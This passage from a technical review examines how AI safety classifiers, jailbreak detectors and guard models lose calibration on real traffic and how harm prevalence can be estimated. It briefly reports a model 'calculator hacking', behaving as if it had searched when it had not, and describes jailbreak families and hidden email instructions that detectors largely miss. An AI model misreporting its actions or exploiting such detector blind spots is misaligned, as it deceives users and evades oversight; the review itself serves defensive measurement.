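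Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared the options directly in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a 14-input score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated average risk in three of the four. They then updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 new labels, repeating each experiment 50 times. About 10% of the students reported an attempt, so 250 labels contained roughly 25 positive cases. With 250 labels, refitting the whole model lowered median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043, and in all 50 repetitions updating only the intercept gave better results than refitting.

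A new intercept also needed a fair number of labels. It met the study's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. Harmful requests usually make up much less than 10% of traffic. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, a company would have to label about 25,000 random requests to find 25 harmful ones.

Light updates also did better than closed testing in a study of lung transplants. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) repeatedly updated a model of one-year survival. The main analysis updated it every quarter, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The score was 0.118 with no updates, 0.118 with a full refit every quarter, 0.116 with closed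 testing, and 0.113 with an intercept adjustment every quarter. Closed testing chose a full refit in five of its 12 updates, each time using a single quarter's data. With more data per update, closed testing and refitting did as well as recalibration but never better.

A light update is not always enough when labels are scarce. In these medical examples, the original models still ranked patients about as well as before, so revision had little to improve. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises that recalibration often does as well as revision when ranking is good and calibration is poor, but that improving the ranking may require revision. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that intercept and slope adjustments run into difficulty when inputs have different effects in the new population. A sample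 with 25 harmful items is usually too small to reveal such differences. A company with so few labels should prefer a new intercept because it can estimate one, but it should leave open whether the inputs' effects have changed.

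## How well do thresholds carry over to real traffic, and what does resetting them recover?

A threshold set on curated prompts tends to produce far more false positives than budgeted on real traffic. Resetting it on real prompts restores the false-positive rate, but some kinds of attack may then go almost undetected. The most direct measurements of both effects come from Tehabsim and colleagues, who tested detectors of jailbreak prompts. These detectors use a chat model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, whereas an ordinary guard model uses only the text.

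### False alarms on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four such detectors and a simple text-based baseline on each of four open chat models, for a total of 20 combinations. For each combination, they set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then counted false alarms on harmless prompts from real use, 500 from ToxicChat (collected from a public chatbot demo) and 500 from WildChat (collected from ChatGPT logs).

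On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms, instead of the 50,000 it planned for at a 5% rate. Another detector, GradSafe, flagged between 7.8% and 30.4%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

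Chance explains only a little of this. A threshold estimated from 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, and most combinations were above that. Their samples of real prompts were larger than the Dolly sample, so they also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly one. The false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, which means the gap comes from the kind of prompt rather than the number.

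The design may exaggerate the gap for MTK and a second detector, a linear probe, because both had other Dolly prompts among their built-in examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts on both detectors, so a threshold set on Dolly was too low for real users' prompts. But GradSafe and the text-based baseline, which were built without Dolly, also exceeded the budget on ToxicChat with all four chat models. Disguised attacks among the "harmless" prompts don't seem to be the cause either, because removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

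Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. A company with no traffic yet should probably calibrate on real prompts from another product before resorting to curated ones, although two collections of real prompts are weak evidence for a general rule.

Companies that keep a guard model's default threshold of 0.5 have the same problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran 13 guard models at that threshold on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 19.8% in its strict mode, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72.1%. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but traffic from a product whose users often write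 this way, such as a pest-control helpline, might not.

### What resetting the threshold recovers

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat and tested them on 500 others. MTK's false-positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. The higher thresholds also caught far fewer attacks, as the table shows for the linear probe. The detection rates are averages over twelve families of attack prompts.

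| Chat model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Before the reset, the probe caught more attacks partly because it flagged more of everything. A company that quotes the detection rate from one threshold and the false-positive rate from the other would report a combination that the probe doesn't achieve at either threshold.

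The averages also don't show that the detectors almost never caught some attack families. With Llama-3 as the chat model, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average after the reset, but only 1 of the 500 prompts in one family, the case mentioned earlier in which AUROC was 0.918. AUROC can be this high when detection is this low because a threshold with a 5% budget flags only prompts that outrank 95% of harmless ones. If every attack in a family outranked exactly 92% of harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.92, but the threshold would catch none of the attacks. If attack and harmless scores instead followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to a detection rate of about 63%. People who read AUROC as a measure of protection are in effect assuming something like the bell curves.

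When scores bunch together like this, a small change in the threshold can have a large effect. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Some companies would accept 2.2 points of extra false positives to catch the whole family. But a threshold set on 1,000 prompts has a true false-positive rate that varies by about 0.7 points from sample to sample, so which prompts happen to be in the calibration sample can noticeably change how much of such a family gets through.

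The released prompts in that family all contained the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts of the same type, each with a different request. MTK caught 0.7% of them with Llama-3 and 11.2% with Llama-2, almost the same as before. Other detectors also missed most attacks in some families. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Under a stricter false-positive limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

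Resetting the threshold cannot close some gaps, because the detector barely distinguishes the attacks from benign prompts. With Llama-3, the linear probe's AUROC for the troublesome family was 0.586, only slightly better than chance. The text-based baseline caught at most about a quarter of attacks overall at the 5% budget, but it caught every prompt in this family on three of the four chat models, even at 1%. Adding a second, quite different detector may therefore help more than moving the threshold of the first, although the combined false alarms must also fit within the budget.

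Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the detector itself, MTK, which scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples of the missed family and reset the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. After a revision like this, a company has to retest every attack family.

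These figures have several limits. ToxicChat and WildChat only stand in for a particular company's traffic, and the "harmless" labels in WildChat came from an automatic system. The chat models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and two of the detectors were partly adaptations of the originals. The attackers used published prompts and didn't try to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better. But not every missed attack is harmful. In a manual audit of 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

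Resetting can also recover performance without any such sacrifice when a model ranks well but its default threshold is in the wrong place. Lek and colleagues found a likely example on ToxicChat. The mid-sized Qwen3Guard model was the best of the 13 guard models at ranking, with 90.5 out of 100 on a measure that ignores the threshold, but its F1 score was only 69.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, ranked less well (84.5) but reached an F1 score of 77.6%. Qwen3Guard would probably close much of that gap with a threshold chosen for this traffic. Lek and colleagues did not test this because they kept every model at 0.5, arguing that deployers often don't know the harm rate they would need to tune the threshold.

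### A guardrail that resetting could not rescue

Resetting a threshold helps only if harmful items tend to score above harmless ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes a guardrail for which this was barely true. The guardrail protects an email agent, a model that reads old messages and writes replies. An outsider can hide an instruction in one of those messages, and the agent may pass it on in a reply that another agent later reads. The guardrail raises an alert when a reply overlaps heavily with the messages the agent retrieved.

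The harmless replies in the test were split equally among four tasks: plain acknowledgements, word-for-word quotations, paraphrases and reuse of a template. The stricter threshold mentioned earlier, which gave no alerts on 192 calibration replies, flagged 7.8% of new replies from one model and 35.9% of those from the other. If the calibration replies had been independent draws from the population the guardrail was later used on, there would have been a 95% chance that the guardrail's false-positive rate was below about 1.6%.

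The request templates and record formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase. The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 request templates, which made them less informative than 192 independent replies would be. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, a threshold set the same way produced no false alerts. A company that draws a large sample from a few customers or standard forms may get the same false reassurance.

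Results at the default threshold of 0.5 show that the score measured copying. It flagged all 123 replies that correctly completed a quotation or template task, where the user had asked for copying, and none of the 96 plain acknowledgements. Replies that carried a working hidden instruction often shared little wording with their source. The AUROC for separating them from harmless replies was 0.64 in the main run and 0.41, worse than guessing, in the earlier one.

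This is why the stricter threshold detected only 1 of 19 harmful replies, and none of 13 in the earlier run. Resetting the threshold on the new templates could reduce false alerts again, but the guardrail would then detect almost nothing. To do better, the guardrail would need what the user had authorised as an additional input, which would mean extending the model.

The test was small and artificial. All 19 harmful replies came from one of the two models, the hidden instruction was a harmless sum, and half of the legitimate tasks involved copying, probably a far larger share than in ordinary email. The false-positive rates are specific to that mix of tasks, but the reason for the false alerts would apply to any product where users often ask for quotations.

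The same paper also found a measurement error worth checking for in other evaluations. In all 21 published configurations of the guardrail, the evaluation code had estimated the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between other thresholds instead of counting flags. One configuration's reported false-positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 1.5%. A company should count flags at the exact threshold it plans to use.

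### What recalibration recovered in guard models

The studies discussed so far concern which items a classifier flags. Liu and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 on whether guard models' scores also work as probabilities. Even the best model for user prompts, WildGuard, had an average calibration error of 14.4%, and the best for model replies, MD-Judge, had 11.4%.

They then tried to correct the scores without retraining the guard models. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias from a blank input and needs no labelled data. The table gives the average calibration error over seven datasets of user prompts.

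| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

The table shows only small gains from contextual calibration on prompts, although Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective there. The method made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this as bias and adds about 5.3 to every item's log-odds of harm, so a prompt rated 0.5% likely to be harmful ends up at 50%. But a blank message is harmless, so a confident "safe" is the right answer. On model replies, contextual calibration increased the average error of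 seven of the nine guard models, while temperature scaling reduced it for eight.

A third method, batch calibration, treats the average score over unlabelled traffic as the bias. This goes wrong when the average is high because the traffic really is harmful. On a dataset that contained only harmful prompts, batch calibration raised Llama-Guard 3's error from 7.6% to 24.9%. On jailbreak prompts, all six guard models that classify prompts still had an error of at least 26% with each of the three methods.

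Temperature scaling worked much better when the labelled examples came from the target population. In a follow-up test on one dataset, a temperature fitted on 450 XSTest examples reduced Llama-Guard's error on prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from the dataset's own training data reduced it to 19.9%, which is still large. On replies, the XSTest temperature raised Llama-Guard 3's error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the temperature from the matching data lowered it to 8.6%.

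Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reports a far bigger improvement than the 2024 results. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The improvement may be larger partly because Hu tested general-purpose models, which were badly overconfident, rather than guard models. But Hu also fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of benchmarks, which a company moving to a new population can't do until it has labels from that population.

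A model can have a low calibration error after scaling and still be a poor moderator. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and was right only 54% of the time overall. Calibrating it took a temperature of 9.0, which pulls its scores towards 0.5 so that its confidence matches its poor accuracy. It still flags 85% of harmless items afterwards, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

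Hu suggests that a company can get calibrated thresholds by fitting a temperature on held-out data, but this is only true if the data have the same harm rate as the traffic. Half of the items in *Safety-Flag* were harmful. If an item with a calibrated score of 0.80 came from traffic where 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, and nothing else had changed, its chance of being harmful would be about 0.4%. The company would also need the prevalence correction.

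Guard models released since 2024 are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4, over seven datasets. The largest Qwen3Guard model had the best average ranking of all 13 models, but its calibration error averaged 13.8% and ranged from 3.2% to 26.9% across datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, 8.8%. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text instead of predicting one word. Its developers ran the comparison themselves and tested only English text, and the method takes several times as much computation as an ordinary guard model.

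Comparing these figures with the 2024 ones to measure progress would be a mistake. Both papers tested WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but Liu and colleagues found an error of 33.8% and Lek and colleagues found 20.6%. Differences in prompt format, data preparation or binning could explain the gap. A company that wants to know whether its recalibration worked should compute the error before and after with the same code on the same items.

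An average over all items can hide the errors that matter most. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Each detector kept a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. On one set of documents, a detector had a calibration error of 6% overall but 91% on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack. If a detector gives those 60 almost no chance of being attacks and is nearly perfect on the rest, its overall error is about 6.5%. With 1 attack in 1,000 documents, its overall error would be about 0.1%.

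In every dataset where Biswas could measure it, the detectors rated the attacks they missed as at least 99% likely to be safe, on average. A review queue for uncertain cases would therefore catch few of these attacks, and so would a slightly lower threshold. A company should calculate the calibration error for known attacks separately, although a sample as small as the 60 attacks here can show little more than whether the error is large.

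## How can harm be counted when it is rare and mostly flagged items are reviewed?

A prevalence correction, a new intercept and an estimate of the miss rate all depend on how common harm is in the target population. A company usually has to estimate this from a few thousand labels, and the estimate is noisy because harm is rare. It is also biased, because reviewers mostly look at items the classifier has already flagged.

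### Random samples contain too few harmful items

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and a company labels 10,000 requests at random. The chance that the sample contains no harmful request at all is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

If reviewers find no harmful items, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a prevalence above about 3 in 10,000, which is three times the true value. If they find one, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000.

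### Sampling more heavily at high scores

The classifier's scores show where harmful items are likely to be. A company can therefore label a larger share of the high-scoring items and correct for this by weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability. If $q_i$ is the probability that item $i$ enters the sample $S$, $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and $N$ is the number of items in the traffic, the estimated prevalence is

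$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

Every item needs some chance of selection, however low its score.

Suppose a company receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier gives a high score to 10,000 requests, including 80 of the harmful ones, and the other 20 are among the remaining 990,000. The company labels a random 5,000 from each group. A high-scoring request has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each harmful one found there counts as 2. A low-scoring request has a 1 in 198 chance, so each harmful one found there counts as 198. Reviewers find about 40 harmful requests in the high-scoring group, which count as 80. In about nine samples out of ten, they find none in the low-scoring group, and the estimate is about 80. In most of the others they find one, which raises the estimate to about 278. The average over many samples is the correct 100, but a single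 estimate is usually a little low and occasionally far too high.

The split of the labels matters a great deal:

| High-scoring items labelled | Other items labelled | Harmful items found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (random sampling) | 9,900 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,700 | 8,300 | 14 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 63 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 141 |

The last split finds the most harmful items but gives the worst estimate, because one harmful item in the low-scoring group would count as 990. It might suit a team collecting examples for retraining, but not one estimating prevalence.

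*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. The system samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

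Their simulations also show that weighting too heavily toward high scores can make the estimate less precise. With violations at about 0.5%, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share of violating items in the sample to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself.

A classifier tuned on other users can still guide the sampling. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the risk score in their simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The weights correct for how the company chose its sample, even when the scores are poor, but the company then needs more labels to get an equally precise estimate. If nearly all attacks of a new kind score low, most samples will miss them, as in the example above.

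Evaluators can also restore realistic proportions to a test set that contains too many positive cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) used 3,232 images of early neoplasia (abnormal growth) in the oesophagus and 23,176 images without it. The researchers expected one image with neoplasia for every 100 without it in practice, so they kept all the images without neoplasia and repeatedly drew about 230 of those with it. Several of the 11 systems they tested ranked images well, but most had low precision at that ratio. A company can do the same with a set of old attacks if they resemble the attacks in its new traffic.

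### When reviewers see only flagged items

In the first section's example of 100,000 items with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the classifier flagged 90 harmful and 999 harmless items and missed 10 harmful ones. Reviewers who see only the flagged items can calculate precision, but they don't know about the 10 missed items, so they would calculate a true-positive rate of 100%.

Suppose the new users phrase harmful requests differently and the true-positive rate falls to 45%. Reviewers find 45 harmful items instead of 90, and the company may conclude that harm has halved. If it applies a prevalence correction based on that count, every score falls, the classifier flags fewer items at the same threshold, and reviewers find even less harm.

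Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors send most patients with a positive test for a biopsy but few of those with a negative one, so the test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) gives the standard correction, which estimates the disease rate among verified patients for each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. If reviewers in the example also check 10,000 of the 98,911 unflagged items and find one that is harmful, it represents about 10 misses, and the estimated true-positive rate is the correct 90%.

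This works only if the choice of which unflagged items to review is unrelated to harm, except in ways the correction accounts for. User reports don't meet this condition. If users report 50 unflagged items and 5 are harmful, treating those 50 as a random sample gives an estimate of nearly 9,900 misses instead of 10. Counting reports isn't a good substitute for sampling either, since Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and measured prevalence.

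Lenders have the same problem in reverse, because they see repayments only from applicants they accept. Credit analysts try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, which they call "reject inference". Hand and Henley concluded in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that data on accepted applicants can't produce reliable estimates without further assumptions or information. A lender can get that information by accepting some applicants it would normally reject, but it will lose money on some of them. A company with a safety classifier can find its misses more cheaply, because it has already let the unflagged items through and only has to label a random sample of them.

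If the classifier blocks a request before the model answers, nobody learns whether the answer would have been harmful, just as a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Reviewers can still judge the request, or the company can generate the answer in a test system without sending it to the user.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A company could try to estimate the rate of harm from the flag rate instead of reviewing random traffic. This method is the black-box shift estimation described earlier, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate $f$, then divides the result by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. When harm is rare, most flags are false positives, so the estimate depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the false-positive rate.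 The table shows the estimates for a flag rate of 1.5%.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.56% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1.6% | −0.11% |

An error of ten percentage points in the true-positive rate changes the estimate by about an eighth, but an error of 0.4 points in the false-positive rate changes it fivefold. False-positive rates often change by more than 0.4 points between populations, as Tehabsim and colleagues found. The negative value in the last row is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong.

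Even a false-positive rate measured on the right population needs many labels. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\hat\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{TPR})+(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{FPR})}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

At low prevalence, $\hat\pi^2$ is tiny and $(1-\hat\pi)^2$ is close to 1, so uncertainty about the false-positive rate dominates. Suppose the company measures a false-positive rate of 1% on 10,000 harmless items from the target population. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%, and this range alone is consistent with a prevalence from 0.34% to 0.78%.

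Reviewing a random sample of flagged items takes much less work. About 34% of flags are correct if prevalence is 0.56%, but only about 7% if it is 0.11%, so a few hundred labels can easily distinguish the two cases. The company doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. It can multiply the flag rate by the measured precision to get the rate of harm the classifier caught, then estimate the misses from a separate sample of unflagged items.

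### When the judges make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct, but real reviewers make mistakes, and companies increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper. A judge's true-positive and false-positive rates both affect the estimate. If 0.1% of items are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but mislabels 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, the estimated prevalence will be about 0.19%. Labelling more items with the same judge reduces the random error in this estimate but does not correct the bias.

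Changing the judge can change the measured rate of harm even when the traffic stays the same. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained human reviewer on items that policy experts had labelled. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than the reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more but had a false-positive rate 3.3 points higher. A majority vote of three models came closer to the reviewer's F1 score than most of the single models.

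A single human reviewer is an imperfect standard. A majority vote of three reviewers beat one reviewer by about 3 points of F1 in both policy areas tested. Jaspers and colleagues note that people searching images disproportionately overlook rare targets, so reviewers may also do worse on real traffic than on a test with many harmful examples. Disagreements among annotators over dialect add further error. The trusted labels should therefore come from several careful reviewers, who should check some items from ordinary traffic.

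Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. The judge labels all $N$ items, trusted reviewers label a random $n$ of them, and the average difference between the two corrects the judge's total:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-m(x_j)\big)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the trusted label. Suppose a judge flags 3,000 of a million items, or 0.30%. Reviewers then label a random 10,000 of the million. The judge flagged 30 of these, but reviewers agree with only 9 of those flags and find 1 harmful item that it missed. The average of $y - m(x)$ is (10 − 30)/10,000, or −0.20 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence is 0.10%. This correction does not require knowing the judge's error rates in advance.

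But when harm is rare, this basic version can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. In the example, the judge made 22 mistakes in a sample with only 10 harmful items, and all 22 add noise to the correction. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.047 percentage points, compared with 0.032 if the company uses only the 10,000 trusted labels. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight reduces the added noise.

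Using the judge's flags to guide the sampling is more effective. If reviewers label 500 of the 3,000 items that the judge flagged and 9,500 of the rest, and the company weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, the standard error falls to about 0.012 points with the same 10,000 trusted labels. Dobi and colleagues likewise recommend estimating a judge's error rates on a subsample drawn and weighted like the main sample, because a judge may make more mistakes on widely viewed or high-risk content.

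### How OpenAI forecasts violations before a release

A new model has no traffic to sample before release, so OpenAI starts with real conversations with the previous model. It removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and uses an automatic grader to count violations. OpenAI calls the result "extrapolated prevalence" in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

The method fills a gap left by ordinary safety tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but OpenAI later counted harassment violations in 0.063% of the model's replies to real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

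In March, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave 56 per 100,000 in April, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave 8.6 in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. Most of this apparent improvement is probably not real. OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates, and when it ran GPT-5.5 and Sol through the same new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment.

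The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts with what the same graders found in real traffic after release. The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

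| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

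Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have left no error above about 2.5-fold. The average error across releases rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when they started from WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold for the newer pipeline. It measured this by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real replies, so the figure excludes any error from changes in what users ask once a new model arrives. The median also doesn't show the larger errors, which OpenAI found mostly in rare categories and considers mostly consistent with chance.

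None of these comparisons tests the grader, because the same grader counts violations in both the forecast and the real traffic. If it misses half of all harassment, both numbers will be half the true figure and still match. At 8.6 flagged replies per 100,000, even a false-positive rate of 0.004% would account for nearly half the count. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, but the Sol forecast doesn't include the grader's error rates or correct for its mistakes.

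The forecasts also cover only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and API traffic, where people who want to hide what they are doing may be more common. The forecasts also don't account for the model's other safeguards, so fewer violations should reach users than they suggest.

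The method cannot reliably detect very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for severe but rare risks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but they note that this wouldn't help if a new model's tools create dangers that old conversations never trigger.

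## When does adjusting the threshold or intercept hide a changed relationship?

Changing the intercept is the right correction if the odds of harm have changed by the same factor for every item. If the odds have risen for some kinds of request and fallen for others, a company can still find an intercept that makes the average prediction match the observed harm rate. The classifier will then look calibrated on average even though it flags the wrong requests.

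### Two topics that change places

Suppose half of an assistant's requests ask it to write a message to a list of people (topic A), and half ask about drug doses (topic B). The classifier correctly predicts a 2% chance of harm for A and 10% for B in the source population. The company then launches a pharmacy version of the assistant that can send emails itself. Scammers discover the email tool, while most dose questions now come from pharmacists. The true harm rates become 20% for A and 4% for B.

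Reviewers label a large random sample and find that 12% of requests are harmful, twice the 6% that the classifier predicts on average. The company fits a new intercept $a$. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, it solves

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(-3.89+a)+\sigma(-2.20+a)\big]=0.12\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx 0.79$$

where −3.89 and −2.20 are the log-odds of 2% and 10%. The new predictions are about 4.3% for A and 19.7% for B. Their average is the correct 12%, but each is wrong by a factor of nearly five, in opposite directions.

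The same rise from 6% to 12% could have come from a pure prevalence shift, in which more of the assistant's users are malicious but malicious users behave as before. The table compares the two cases for 10,000 requests. The threshold lies between the two topics' scores, so the classifier flags all of topic B and none of topic A.

| | Source population | After a pure prevalence shift | After the topics change places |
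|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate in topic A | 2% | 4.2% | 20% |
| True harm rate in topic B | 10% | 19.2% | 4% |
| Overall harm rate | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 500 of 600 | 1,000 of 1,200 | 200 of 1,200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 4,500 of 9,400 | 4,213 of 8,800 | 4,800 of 8,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

After a pure prevalence shift, the correction would be almost exactly right. After the topics change places, the classifier misses 1,000 of the 1,200 harmful requests, while flagging half the traffic at random would have caught about 600. No other threshold helps much, because a threshold below 4.3% flags everything and one above 19.7% flags nothing. If the company blocks requests at a predicted risk of 5%, it blocks the same requests before and after the recalibration.

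The company can't distinguish the two cases by the overall harm rate or by the flag rate, which is 52% in one and 50% in the other. Reviewing only flagged items would be worse, because the share of correct flags falls from 10% to 4% and the company might conclude that harm has more than halved when it has doubled.

The two topics need corrections in opposite directions. The odds of harm in topic A have risen about twelvefold, an increase of 2.51 in log-odds. In topic B they have fallen to three-eighths of their old value, a decrease of 0.98. The fitted intercept of 0.79 lies between the two corrections, so it is too low for topic A and too high for topic B.

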